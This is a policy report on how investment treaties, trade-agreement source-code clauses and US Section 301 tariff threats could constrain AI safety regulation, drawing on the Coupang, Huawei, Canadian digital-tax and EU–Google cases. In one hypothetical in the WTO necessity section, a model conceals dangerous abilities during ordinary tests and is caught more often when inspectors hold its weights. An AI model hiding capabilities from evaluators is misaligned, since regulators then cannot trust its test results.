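A claim of unfair and inequitable treatment gives the developer a better chance, depending on how the regulator behaved. If the regulator raised the pass mark after seeing the results, refused to disclose them and gave the developer no hearing, the developer would call this arbitrary and a denial of due process. The state would reply that publishing the test questions could help someone build a weapon, that the danger was urgent and that the developer could appeal to the local courts. Tribunals often defer to regulators on technical questions, but are less likely to defer on whether a company was allowed to answer the case against it.

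Under the US–Korea agreement, the developer couldn't win just by showing that it had expected to keep selling the model. Under an amendment agreed in 2018, disappointing an investor's expectations is not, by itself, a breach. Older US treaties with central and eastern European countries have no such limit. Under one of those, a developer with a written approval from the year before could make a stronger claim based on its expectations.

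A developer that won might recover only part of its losses. Suppose the model earned 10 a month, so the fifteen-month ban cost the developer 150. A fair procedure would also have taken the model off the market for three months while the developer fixed and retested it, so the breach caused only the other twelve months of losses, worth 120. If the model had a 60% chance of passing a fair retest, a tribunal might award 0.6 × 120 = 72. Some tribunals would refuse to estimate that chance and would award either the full 120 or nothing.

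Causation can keep a dispute going for years. Elliott, an American hedge fund, brought a claim against South Korea in 2018 over government interference in a Samsung merger, and won an award. In February 2026 an English court sent the case back to the tribunal. The ruling removed about 160 billion won in compensation that Korea had faced, according to *Korea Prevails in Section 67 Challenge at the English Court* (South Korea's Ministry of Justice, 2026). In its submission that April, Elliott Associates (2026) described the remaining question, whether the officials' breaches had caused its loss, as narrow.

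In the invented case, if the defence cost 8 and the state had a 30% chance of losing, the state would expect to pay 8 + 0.3 × 72 = 29.6. A health or finance ministry would notice that sum, but it is less than a tenth of the 330 in the earlier waiting example, where the possible award was 3,000. An order against one model that leaves the rest of a business running shouldn't normally lead to an award as large as 3,000.

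A general testing duty is safer still. If every developer of a frontier model must spend 5 a year on tests, the subsidiary keeps nearly all its value and nobody has singled it out. The duty might breach the treaty if a similar domestic company escaped it. Otherwise the claim is weak, and the developer would recover little even if it won, so the claim would mainly serve to deter regulation.

As with investor claims generally, the bigger risk comes from how the regulator applies the law. The government can reduce that risk, without weakening the law, by publishing the standard in advance, giving written reasons for decisions and allowing a retest.

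### Coupang and South Korea

The most relevant ongoing dispute is over a data leak at Coupang, an American-listed online retailer that makes more than 90% of its sales in South Korea. In November 2025 Coupang disclosed that a former employee had gained access to about 33 million customer accounts. Several Korean agencies then investigated the company.

On 22 January 2026 two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Altimeter, which said they owned more than $1.5 billion of Coupang's shares, used the treaty and trade-law channels at once. In their *Notice of Intent to Bring Arbitration Claims Against the Republic of Korea* (2026), they accused the government of using the leak as a pretext to help Coupang's Korean and Chinese rivals. The formal claimants are Greenoaks' two founders, and the investment they want protected is their interest in Coupang. They allege discrimination, unfair treatment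 and expropriation, and put their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. One founder, Neil Mehta, sits on Coupang's board but says he acted independently of the company, according to Axios' *U.S. investors sue South Korea over Coupang "discrimination"* (2026).

The notice was plainly meant to change what regulators were doing. Greenoaks and Altimeter wrote that their main goal was "corrective action" and that they would seek billions of dollars if Korea did not stop.

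The investors' best evidence may be what politicians said. According to the notice, President Lee Jae Myung called for fines "so severe that they go out of business" on companies that break data-security rules, and the prime minister told regulators to act as if they were wiping out mafias. The investors also say that at least 14 agencies were involved, and that some examined matters as remote from the leak as merchant loans. Korea denies discrimination. But an AI regulator with a good case against a model could find that case harder to defend if ministers had talked like this before the tests were finished.

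The comparison with Korean companies is less clear. The investors point out that SK Telecom, a Korean mobile operator, was fined $91 million after a cyberattack exposed data on at least 23 million customers. Coupang's eventual fine for its leak was about three and a half times as large. But Korean law ties the maximum fine to revenue, and Coupang has much more revenue. A tribunal would also have to compare how badly each company had protected its data.

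Coupang says the former employee kept data from only about 3,000 accounts, while Korea's privacy regulator puts the leak at about 37.5 million people. The business professor Kim Dae-jong explained in an interview that Korea treats unauthorised access as a leak in itself, while American rules generally give more weight to the risk of actual harm (구, 2026, *쿠팡 제재 1조원대*). An AI developer could make a similar complaint if its model failed a safety test but had not hurt anyone.

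Three more investment firms filed notices of intent in February, according to Financial News' *Three More Coupang Shareholders File ISDS Notices of Intent* (2026). A notice only announces a planned claim, and investors must wait 90 days before filing for arbitration. The first two firms could have filed from 22 April and the others from 12 May. By the end of November 2026, no arbitration filing had become public.

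Greenoaks and Altimeter had also asked the US government to act, in their *Petition for Relief Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026). They withdrew it on 9 March, before USTR had opened an investigation. They said that USTR was planning broader cases, which made a petition about one company redundant, and that their "potential" treaty action would continue. In May, USTR's list of cases, *Section 301 Investigations*, still recorded the matter only as a petition. Pressure on Korea continued after the withdrawal. In July a US House committee accused Korea of discriminating against Coupang, which Korean authorities rejected as one-sided, according to The Straits Times' *US House committee says South Korea discriminated against Coupang* (2026).

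Korea kept enforcing its rules. In June its privacy regulator fined Coupang a record 624.7 billion won (about $460 million). The leak accounted for 423.6 billion won, and the other 201.1 billion won was mostly for collecting records of members' online activity without permission. In September a court refused to suspend an inspection by the competition regulator, whose chairman said it would continue to apply the law regardless of nationality, according to Lee (2026) in *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks*.

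Coupang challenged the fines in the Korean courts in October, as The News International (2026) reported. In November a court left the fine for the leak in force for now but suspended the other part, according to 구. Because a domestic court made that decision, it is not evidence of regulatory chill. Later that month the White House was still calling Korea's treatment of Coupang discriminatory.

So far, this is evidence that a threatened claim doesn't necessarily stop a regulator. The fine was smaller than the investors had warned, when they said it could exceed $800 million, but the regulator had never come close to the legal maximum for any company. Korea also has unusual experience of defending claims. In March 2026 a tribunal dismissed all of the Swiss lift maker Schindler's claims and ordered it to pay about $6.4 million towards Korea's legal costs, according to the South Korean Ministry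 of Justice's *Korean Government Prevails Fully in USD 216.9 Million Schindler ISDS Case* (2026). A government facing its first claim might be more easily deterred.

The investors would also struggle to prove their losses. Coupang's shares fell 50.7% between the last trading day before it disclosed the leak and late September 2026, but Lee (2026), in *Coupang's Korean dominance*, notes that regulators didn't cause the whole fall. Compensation vouchers and weaker demand contributed to a $266 million loss in the first quarter. The shares rose on 11 June, when the size of the data fine became known. A tribunal would have to separate the effect of any unlawful government conduct from the effect of the leak.

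### Huawei and Sweden

Huawei's claim against Sweden is closer in substance to an AI safety dispute, because the government acted to prevent a future harm. In October 2020, on the advice of the armed forces and the security service, Sweden's telecoms regulator barred equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, from the central functions of new 5G networks. Operators had until January 2025 to remove the companies' existing equipment from those functions.

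Huawei lost in the Swedish courts, and in January 2022 it began arbitration at ICSID under a 1982 treaty between China and Sweden. The case was still pending in early 2025. Huawei had warned within months of the ban that it might bring a claim, but Sweden kept the ban throughout.

Huawei had Swedish subsidiaries and had sold network equipment in the country for years, so it could show that it had an investment more easily than many AI developers could. Sweden excluded it mainly because of the risk that the Chinese state could influence the company, so Huawei could not remove the objection by improving its products. In the hypothetical AI case, the regulator has test results for a particular model, and the developer can fix the model and try again, which should make the order easier to defend as proportionate than Huawei's exclusion.

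The wording on security could matter even more. The treaty that Huawei is using has no general security exception. The US–Korea agreement has a very strong one, which lets a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. If Korea invoked this clause in an investor claim, the tribunal would have to accept that it applied, so Korea could defeat the claim without proving that its safety test was sound. Korea could plausibly use the clause to defend an order to withdraw a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not a fine for leaking delivery addresses. The clause would not protect Korean exporters if Washington responded with tariffs.

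## What trade agreements forbid: source code, technical standards and services rules

Wording matters as much in trade agreements, which governments enforce against one another, as it does in investment treaties. A few words can determine whether a regulator may see a developer's source code before a model goes on sale or only after an investigation has begun.

### What source-code clauses cover

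The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA, bars its members from requiring access to another member's source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers any algorithm "expressed in that source code", according to the text in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. Regulators and courts may still demand code or algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, if they guard against leaks.

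The *Agreement between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* (2019), available in "The World and Japan" Database, uses almost the same words. Other agreements differ more.

| Agreement | Algorithms covered? | What it bars | What regulators may still demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA and US–Japan | Yes | Access as a condition of market entry | Code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination |
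| CPTPP | No | The same, but only for mass-market software | Changes to code so that it complies with the law |
| EU–Singapore | No | Access as a condition of market entry | Code before or after sale, to check compliance with laws that serve a legitimate public aim |
| EU–UK | No | Any requirement to give access | Code needed to protect the safety of users online |

The CPTPP clause dates from the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, and IP-Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 Free Software No Harm No Foul* (2015) reproduces it as first published. The clause excludes software used for critical infrastructure but has no express exception for regulators who want to read the code, so they would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions. In an expert report on the CPTPP's digital chapter, PECC (2025) called for a comprehensive review, partly because of advances in AI.

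The EU–Singapore *Agreement on Digital Trade* (Council of the European Union, 2025) is the most useful to an AI regulator because its list of legitimate aims includes "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence". It took effect in February 2026.

These clauses protect only companies from the countries that signed them. The United States could invoke USMCA against a Canadian testing law. It is not in the CPTPP, however, and has no trade agreement with the EU or Britain that contains a source-code clause, so it has no such clause to use against the EU's AI Act.

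### Testing safety duties against the text

A duty to submit evaluation results or incident reports shouldn't conflict with any of these four clauses, because both describe how a model behaves and don't reveal its code. If a regulator needed the code to understand an incident, it could open an investigation, and the USMCA exception would then apply.

Access to model weights is harder to classify. Programmers write source code, while training produces weights, which are usually stored in separate files. Weights probably fall outside the USMCA clause, because it protects algorithms only if they are expressed in source code. A developer could still argue that weights are part of an algorithm, which USMCA defines as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem. The point is uncertain enough that ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights among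 the possible results of the agreement's current review. ICPA found no published American or Mexican proposal for the whole digital chapter.

A conflict is more likely if a regulator wants to read code before a model goes on sale, for example to check how a safety filter works. A law that made every developer deposit its training code with the regulator before each release would make access a condition of sale, and a routine deposit is hard to describe as a "specific" examination. The government would have a stronger legal defence if its regulator opened a separate examination of each model and asked only for the code it needed. The developer's home state might still object that examining every model makes the exception as wide as the rule. The EU–Singapore agreement avoids this argument by allowing access before sale.

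Third-party audits also raise the question of who may receive the code. USMCA refers to making code available "to the regulatory body", so a law that forced a developer to show it to a private auditor could be challenged. The US–Japan exception doesn't specify a recipient. The EU–Singapore agreement explicitly allows access by private bodies that check conformity under powers delegated by a government. Under other agreements, a government could let auditors test the model and read its documentation, and have the regulator handle any request for code.

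### A clause that changed a draft law

At least one source-code clause has already affected an AI law. In an internal note on 9 April 2021, the European Commission's trade department asked for changes to the draft AI Act so that it would comply with the EU–UK agreement. The draft gave outside assessors and national authorities "full" access to the source code of high-risk systems. Trade officials wanted to delete "full", let assessors see the code only to check conformity, and add confidentiality duties. The proposal that the Commission published later that month included all of these changes. The news site EURACTIV reported the note, and *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the trade policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation, quotes EURACTIV's account.

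This is good evidence that treaties influence drafting, but weaker evidence of regulatory chill. No foreign government is reported to have threatened the EU, and the officials were applying an agreement the EU had signed less than four months earlier. Companies worried about trade secrets would probably have asked for similar limits anyway.

The final Act still lets national authorities see a high-risk system's source code if they need it to check conformity and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. The 2021 draft had no duties for general-purpose models, but the final Act adds them and lets the Commission request access to these models through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

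### When an AI rule concerns goods, and when services

WTO law applies even where no source-code clause does. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers mandatory rules about the characteristics of goods. A requirement that the AI model inside a car or a household robot pass a safety test would probably be a technical regulation under the agreement. The government would then have to treat foreign and domestic products alike, and the test could not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim such as safety.

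Most people use frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service than a good. The WTO's services agreement, GATS, would then apply. Its main obligations are to let foreign suppliers into the market and to treat them no worse than domestic ones, and they bind a country only in the sectors it has listed. Most of these lists date from the 1990s, so lawyers have to argue over whether an entry for data processing includes a chatbot.

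A model that users download and run themselves is harder to classify. A footnote in the Trans-Pacific text, which appears in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Chapitre 14*, expressly leaves open whether trade in digital products is trade in goods or services. If the same model is available online and inside a device, a testing duty could face arguments under both the goods and the services agreements.

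### The necessity test and the exceptions

GATS allows measures that would otherwise breach it if they are necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life or health. It also allows measures necessary to enforce other lawful rules, including safety rules. The public-order exception applies only when there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The US–Japan agreement borrows these exceptions, so they could also justify a breach of its source-code clause.

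To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They then consider whether the complaining government has identified a less restrictive alternative that the defending government could reasonably use and that would protect people equally well.

Suppose a regulator demands a model's weights to look for dangerous abilities that the model conceals during ordinary tests. In a hypothetical trial on 100 models with such abilities, inspectors detect them in 85 models when they have the weights, but in only 60 when they can only send the models questions. The complaining government can't win by proposing questions alone, because that would protect people less well. If a longer set of questions detected the abilities in 84 models, the demand for weights would be much harder to defend. A regulator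 therefore has both a legal and a scientific reason to measure how much access to the weights improves detection.

A necessary measure can still fail if the government applies it unfairly. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American bans on online gambling, and in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the bans were necessary to protect public morals or public order. The United States still lost part of the case because it hadn't shown that a law on horse racing also barred domestic companies from taking remote bets. An AI regulator that tested foreign models but exempted those of a national champion would have the same problem.

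The European Data Protection Supervisor warned in *Opinion 4/2025* (2025) that the EU–Singapore agreement might force the EU to justify its privacy laws under strict trade tests. It also wanted data protection added to the list of reasons for demanding source code.

The WTO's security exceptions are of limited use for AI safety. Apart from military supplies and nuclear material, they cover only action taken during war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might justify action on health grounds, but it would not obviously create an emergency between states. The US–Japan agreement has no such limit and allows any measure that a government considers necessary for its essential security.

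A formal WTO case may also end without a binding result. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing, unless both sides have agreed to a substitute procedure.

### Complaints that never become disputes

Governments more often press their objections in WTO committees. Members must notify one another of draft technical regulations that could significantly affect trade, and any member can object at regular meetings. Barlow and colleagues found 93 food, drink and tobacco rules that governments had challenged in this way between 1995 and 2016. Only one, Australia's plain packaging law, led to a formal dispute. Governments challenged 61% of the rules while they were still drafts, and raised 47% of the challenges at three or more meetings.

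In 2013 Chile proposed a stop sign covering at least 20% of the front of unhealthy food packages. The United States, the EU and others objected on eight occasions. The sign Chile eventually required covered 4–7% of the package and came three years late. Colombia dropped its planned health warnings on alcohol after objections at five meetings. But Barlow and colleagues chose these cases because the rules had changed, and domestic food and drink companies also had reasons to lobby against them.

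Under WTO rules, a technical regulation that follows a recognised international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary barrier to trade. When Thailand used World Health Organization guidance as the basis for restricting infant formula marketing, the United States objected that the guidance didn't count as an international standard. A country that based its model tests on advice from an AI safety institute could face the same objection.

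Governments have also used committees to challenge digital rules that affect services. In 2017 the United States raised concerns about China's cybersecurity law in the WTO's services council, but China kept the law. A smaller country might have found it harder to ignore repeated objections from the United States, even without a formal case.

### Washington's reversal in 2023

The United States did more than any other country to spread source-code clauses. It called the rules in its own agreements a "gold standard", according to *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*, and USTR listed protection against forced disclosure of source code among its aims. In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew support for rules on source code and cross-border data in WTO talks on electronic commerce. It said it wanted to leave room for governments, including its own, to decide how to regulate technology.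 The text that most of the negotiating countries settled on in July 2024 has no source-code clause.

The reversal changed only what the United States was asking for. USMCA and the US–Japan agreement remained in force, so Canada and Japan gained no new freedom to demand source code. But the reversal showed that an American government could see these clauses as a risk to its own regulation. The second Trump administration has since resumed seeking them, often in broader terms.

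### Digital clauses in the reciprocal trade agreements

By August 2026 the United States had concluded Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. CCIA, an American technology industry association, quotes their digital clauses in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures and notify each other.

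CCIA groups the clauses by the type of barrier they address, such as digital taxes or limits on data transfers, and has no category for AI regulation. General clauses could still apply to an AI law. Most of the agreements bar partners from discriminating against American digital services, although the Bangladesh text covers only digital products. Malaysia obtained a footnote affirming its right to regulate in the public interest.

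Suppose Malaysia required safety tests for all models above a certain level of computing power, and the rule covered five American models, two Chinese ones and no Malaysian ones. A claim of discrimination would be weak, because the rule would treat every developer above the threshold alike. The claim would be stronger if Malaysia had set the threshold just above the computing power of a popular Chinese rival. The agreements' clauses on digital taxes prohibit discrimination "in law or in fact", but those on digital services don't include these words. Malaysia could therefore argue that the services clauses don't cover a neutral rule that happens to apply mostly to American companies, though the United States would probably disagree.

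The source-code clauses are much broader than USMCA's. They bar a partner from making American companies give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. Model weights would almost certainly count as proprietary knowledge, and unpublished evaluation results might too. But the exception for specific investigations and inspections mentions only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. If Argentina required developers to let inspectors examine a model's weights before release, that requirement would appear to fall under the ban and outside the exception.

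CCIA describes these clauses as safeguards against forced technology transfer and stresses that regulators keep their powers to investigate. The negotiators probably had mainly that purpose in mind, and a sensible reading would let an inspector examine weights during a genuine safety investigation. However, the enforcement clauses that CCIA quotes don't send disagreements to an independent tribunal. If the United States thinks a partner has broken the agreement, it must seek consultations "when practicable" and can then act under its own law. The Bangladesh agreement lets the United States penalize a breach by reimposing the tariff rate it announced in April 2025.

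A partner can't wait for a ruling on what the clause means, as New Zealand did with plain packaging. It can only ask Washington, which gives officials a reason to consult American negotiators before drafting an AI law, even though these enforcement clauses don't require it. Indonesia has already agreed to much closer supervision of an unrelated customs reform, under which it must meet USTR every two weeks. The United States can terminate its agreement with Jordan if Jordan signs a digital trade agreement with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". This could discourage Jordan from joining a digital agreement with common rules on AI, depending on who else signed it.

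In its 2025 trade and investment deal, South Korea agreed that American companies would face neither discrimination nor "unnecessary barriers" under its laws on digital services. CCIA regards this as a political commitment, not a binding one. But the promise on "unnecessary barriers" gives companies broader grounds for complaint than the one on discrimination, because an American developer could use it against a testing duty that applies equally to Korean companies.

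### Do the clauses leave regulators enough room?

Public Citizen (2025) objects that USMCA lets regulators see code only after they have opened a specific investigation, which may be after harm has occurred. Regulators may also need the code to find grounds for investigating. Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) argues that source-code clauses hinder conformity checks and audits of AI systems, and proposes revisions. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, similarly criticizes the EU–India agreement, whose exceptions mostly let regulators react to problems rather than look for them.

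These concerns are strongest for ordinary software that makes decisions about people, such as a credit-scoring system, where a regulator may have to read the code to find a fault. They are weaker for frontier models, because a regulator can find grounds for an investigation by testing the model, reading incident reports or listening to whistleblowers. Reading the training code also wouldn't reveal everything a model can do, because the model's abilities depend on its weights.

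Some criticism also underrates the newer exceptions. The consumer group BEUC worried in *Key points on EU Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) that the source-code clause could limit enforcement of the AI Act, and EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, fears that such clauses could severely limit audits despite their exceptions. But the Singapore text allows access to source code before sale and recognises AI safety as a legitimate aim, so a well-prepared regulator should be able to enforce the Act under it. The EU–UK clause is more worrying because its exception for regulators is limited to the safety of users online, which may not cover a model that helps an attacker harm people who have never used it.

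The software industry argues that governments have used market access to obtain valuable technology. The industry group BSA wants trade agreements to prohibit this, with some exceptions for regulators' needs. Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold code from competitors but a weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator bound to confidentiality. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that disclosure can happen in stages and to limited audiences, so trade secrecy justifies much less opacity than companies tend to claim.

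Safety is another reason to limit copying of frontier models. Anyone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a small regulator may have much weaker security than the developer. Inspectors could instead examine the weights on the developer's secured computers and take away only their results. That would meet the treaties' requirement to protect against leaks, although it still counts as access under the reciprocal agreements.

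## Tariff threats against digital rules

If a country breaks one of the reciprocal agreements, the United States can respond under its own law, most likely with tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It can do the same to a country that never signed one. So far it has threatened such tariffs mainly over taxes on online revenue, competition laws and platform rules, which is only indirect evidence of how the United States would respond to AI safety duties.

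### How a Section 301 case works

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a procedure with six main steps.

1. **Petition or self-initiation.** Any interested person can ask USTR to investigate, and USTR has 45 days to decide. (The investors in Coupang withdrew their petition just as that period ended.) USTR can also open a case itself, as it did with Brazil and with German drug prices.
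2. **Notice and consultation.** USTR publishes a notice and must ask the foreign government for talks. If a trade agreement covers the dispute and the talks fail, USTR must also use that agreement's dispute procedure.
3. **Comments and hearing.** Companies, governments and others can send in evidence and testify.
4. **Finding.** USTR decides whether the foreign practice burdens American commerce, which includes services and investment. It normally has 12 months. If it finds the practice "unjustifiable" or in breach of a trade agreement, it must act. If it finds the practice "unreasonable or discriminatory", it can choose whether to act.
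5. **Action.** USTR can impose tariffs, withdraw trade concessions or sign a binding agreement with the foreign government.
6. **Review.** The action ends after four years unless someone asks to continue it. The tariffs that the United States imposed on China in 2018 survived their first review, and a second began in May 2026.

The statute's most important word for AI rules is "unreasonable," which covers unfair and inequitable practices even if they break no international obligation. A testing requirement that treats every developer alike could therefore still be a target.

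USTR also does not need a WTO ruling to act under Section 301, unless its complaint is that a country broke WTO rules. From 1995 until the first Trump administration, the United States mostly used Section 301 to prepare WTO cases, but it then began to impose tariffs on its own authority. In 2020 a WTO panel found that the tariffs on China broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases, and kept the tariffs.

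The procedure can also run much faster than the statute requires, so a government counting on a year to negotiate may get less than three months. On 12 March 2026 USTR opened investigations into 60 economies that, in its view, did not properly ban imports made with forced labour. It announced its findings 82 days later, according to Covington. The tariffs took effect on 24 July, within hours of the final announcement and 134 days after the cases began. Brazil's case, by contrast, took almost 11 months to reach a finding, and the investigation into manufacturing capacity, which began a day before the forced-labour one, took more than eight months.

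### From emergency powers to Section 301

In 2025 President Trump imposed most of his country-wide tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not allow these tariffs. The administration replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff that expired in July, and prepared Section 301 cases in the meantime. Thompson Hine (2026), a law firm, noted in March that USTR had said these cases would address many of the issues behind the earlier tariffs.

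A president could previously use the emergency law to impose a tariff within days, on grounds as general as the trade deficit. A Section 301 tariff requires a complaint about a particular foreign practice, so an administration that wants tariffs now has a reason to look for foreign rules it can object to. But the procedure also gives the other government some warning, and the public record of the complaint makes it easier to tell pressure over a safety duty from pressure over steel.

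USTR can benefit from Section 301 without opening a case. In April 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told a congressional committee that his office had some possible Section 301 actions "in draft". He wanted "outcomes" on digital rules from the EU, Australia and South Korea rather than tariffs for their own sake, according to The Korea Times' *USTR seeks ‘outcomes’ on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU* (2026).

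### How often the threats have worked

In the standard study, the 1994 book *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy*, the economists Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Ann Elliott judged about half of 72 Section 301 cases successful. A case counted as a success if the United States at least partly achieved its negotiating aims, so a government that conceded only a little could count as having yielded. That rate is close to the 56% that Drezner found for threats the United States never carried out.

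These figures are a rough guide at best. USTR chose which cases to pursue, and it may have preferred governments it expected to give way. Many of the cases also sought to open markets to goods such as farm products. Letting in more foreign beef gives consumers cheaper food, which makes the concession easier for a government to defend at home than dropping a safety rule. Most of the data also predate the WTO.

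### Taxes and bills that governments dropped

Canada is the clearest recent example. Its digital services tax took 3% of large technology companies' annual revenue from Canadian users above C$20 million, retroactive to 2022. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump ended trade talks because of the tax and promised a new tariff within a week. Two days later Canada announced that it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed.

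The United States made a specific threat, the Canadian government plainly knew about it, and the withdrawal followed almost immediately. The finance department also presented the withdrawal as a way to support the trade negotiations, which is direct evidence of motive. Canadian business groups had opposed the tax for years, but the finance minister was still saying in June that it would go ahead. The government gave up a tax that Canada's budget watchdog had expected to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, and it got little in return. In August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and in October Trump ended the talks again, this time over a television advertisement. The United States never opened a Section 301 case over the tax.

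France is a more doubtful case. In October 2025 the lower house of parliament voted to double the country's digital services tax to 6%, but the increase never took effect. Greer told Congress, "we've helped prevent that". The French finance minister had warned legislators that a disproportionate tax would bring disproportionate retaliation. But the government had not wanted the increase anyway, and the lower house later rejected the part of the budget that contained it, leaving the existing 3% tax in place.

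South Korea retreated twice from plans to regulate large platforms, probably for different reasons. In December 2023 its competition regulator proposed a law resembling the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. American business groups objected, but so did Korean platforms and start-ups. In September 2024 the regulator switched to a milder plan to identify dominant platforms only after a suspected abuse. Domestic opposition could explain that change on its own. In 2025 lawmakers from a new governing party promoted stronger bills, but set aside the one on monopolies while Korea negotiated over tariffs. Some of them cited the trade talks as a reason, so outside pressure is a better explanation for the second retreat.

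### Brazil's 25% tariff

Brazil is the only country on which the second Trump administration has imposed a Section 301 tariff partly because of digital rules. USTR opened the case on 15 July 2025 "at the specific direction of the President", according to Covington. The case covered digital trade and electronic payments, including Brazil's state-run payment system Pix. It also covered Brazil's preferential tariffs for other countries, its enforcement of anti-corruption law, patents and copyright, access for American ethanol, and illegal deforestation.

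USTR found against Brazil in June 2026, and a 25% tariff took effect on 22 July. It exempts many products, such as aircraft and some farm goods. The total rate is 37.5% for goods that also face the 12.5% forced-labour tariff.

USTR imposed a single 25% tariff for all the grounds together, so nobody can say how much of it is due to digital rules. Trump had also announced a 50% tariff on Brazil a few days before the case began, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Washington responds to digital regulation alone, but it shows that a digital complaint can end in a tariff. The threat didn't stop Brazil's government from proposing new digital rules. In September 2025, with the investigation under way, it sent Congress a bill on competition in digital markets. In November 2026, USTR asked for comments on changing the Brazilian tariff,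 according to the news list published with USTR (2026).

### The EU's fines on Google

The European Commission planned to fine Google's advertising business in early September 2025 but held back at the last minute, reportedly because the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. Gizmodo noted that the EU and the United States had issued a joint statement on a trade deal only weeks before. The delay looks like enforcement chill, but it lasted only a few days. On 5 September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, and Trump threatened a Section 301 case the same day (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*).

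Fear of retaliation could have affected the remedy more than the fine. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Commission repeated its preliminary view that Google should sell part of the business, but said it would first consider Google's own proposal. A sale would have hurt Google far more than the fine. But letting a company propose its own remedy is normal in competition cases, so the decision to wait doesn't show that the Commission feared retaliation.

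In November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered to lower the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the EU relaxed its digital rules. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, replied that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). In April 2026 Šefčovič offered a "digital dialogue" but again ruled out changing legislation (Euronews, 2026).

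On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google another €890 million, this time under the DMA. Of this, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results, and €430 million was for restricting how app developers could point customers to cheaper offers outside Google's app store. Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

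The fine was small compared with the DMA's maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company would be around $40 billion. The case also took longer than the DMA investigations into Apple and Meta, which the Commission opened on the same day, 25 March 2024. It fined those two companies after 13 months and Google after 28. Trade tension may have contributed to the delay, but Google spent part of that time proposing and testing changes to its search results, which is a good reason for a regulator to wait and perhaps to impose a smaller fine.

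### Did the United States open a case against the EU?

Two days before the fine, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that American lawmakers had asked Trump to open a Section 301 case against the DMA and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal online content. On the day of the fine, Greer said that a real dialogue "can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026).

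A day later Trump announced an immediate investigation into what he called the robbing of American companies. Superville and Binkley (2026) report in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* that he also predicted the fines would be "entirely reversed" and the EU would face a substantial tariff. His post listed penalties against Apple, Meta, Amazon and Google. The $15 billion he gave for Apple seems to be mostly unpaid Irish tax, which the EU's top court ordered the company to pay in 2024 and which was not a fine.

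The announcement did not formally open a case. USTR still had to publish a notice and define the scope, and it had done neither by 27 July, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). It apparently had still not opened one by 2 November. The Congressional Research Service briefing updated that day lists six investigations opened since 2025, and none is about the EU's digital rules.

Without a notice, the threatened case has no official scope, so whether it would cover the AI Act is unknown. Greer's statement is about Google's fines, the DMA and a state-backed loan to Airbus, and doesn't mention the AI Act. The DMA dispute does involve AI in one respect, because the Commission and Google are still discussing how the search decision applies to Google's AI-generated answers. But that decision concerns a duty to treat competitors fairly, so an American complaint about it would not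 put pressure on model testing.

Washington kept using the threat without a formal case. In October, the Commission told EU governments that the United States had again warned it would not lower tariffs on steel and a range of other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

The 15% tariff on EU goods that USTR proposed on 25 November 2026 belongs to a different case, in which USTR found that the EU and 13 other economies have too much manufacturing capacity. For the EU, it cited a manufacturing sector worth about 16% of GDP, compared with no more than 10% in the United States (Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026)). Comments are due on 5 January 2027, and a hearing is set for 25 January.

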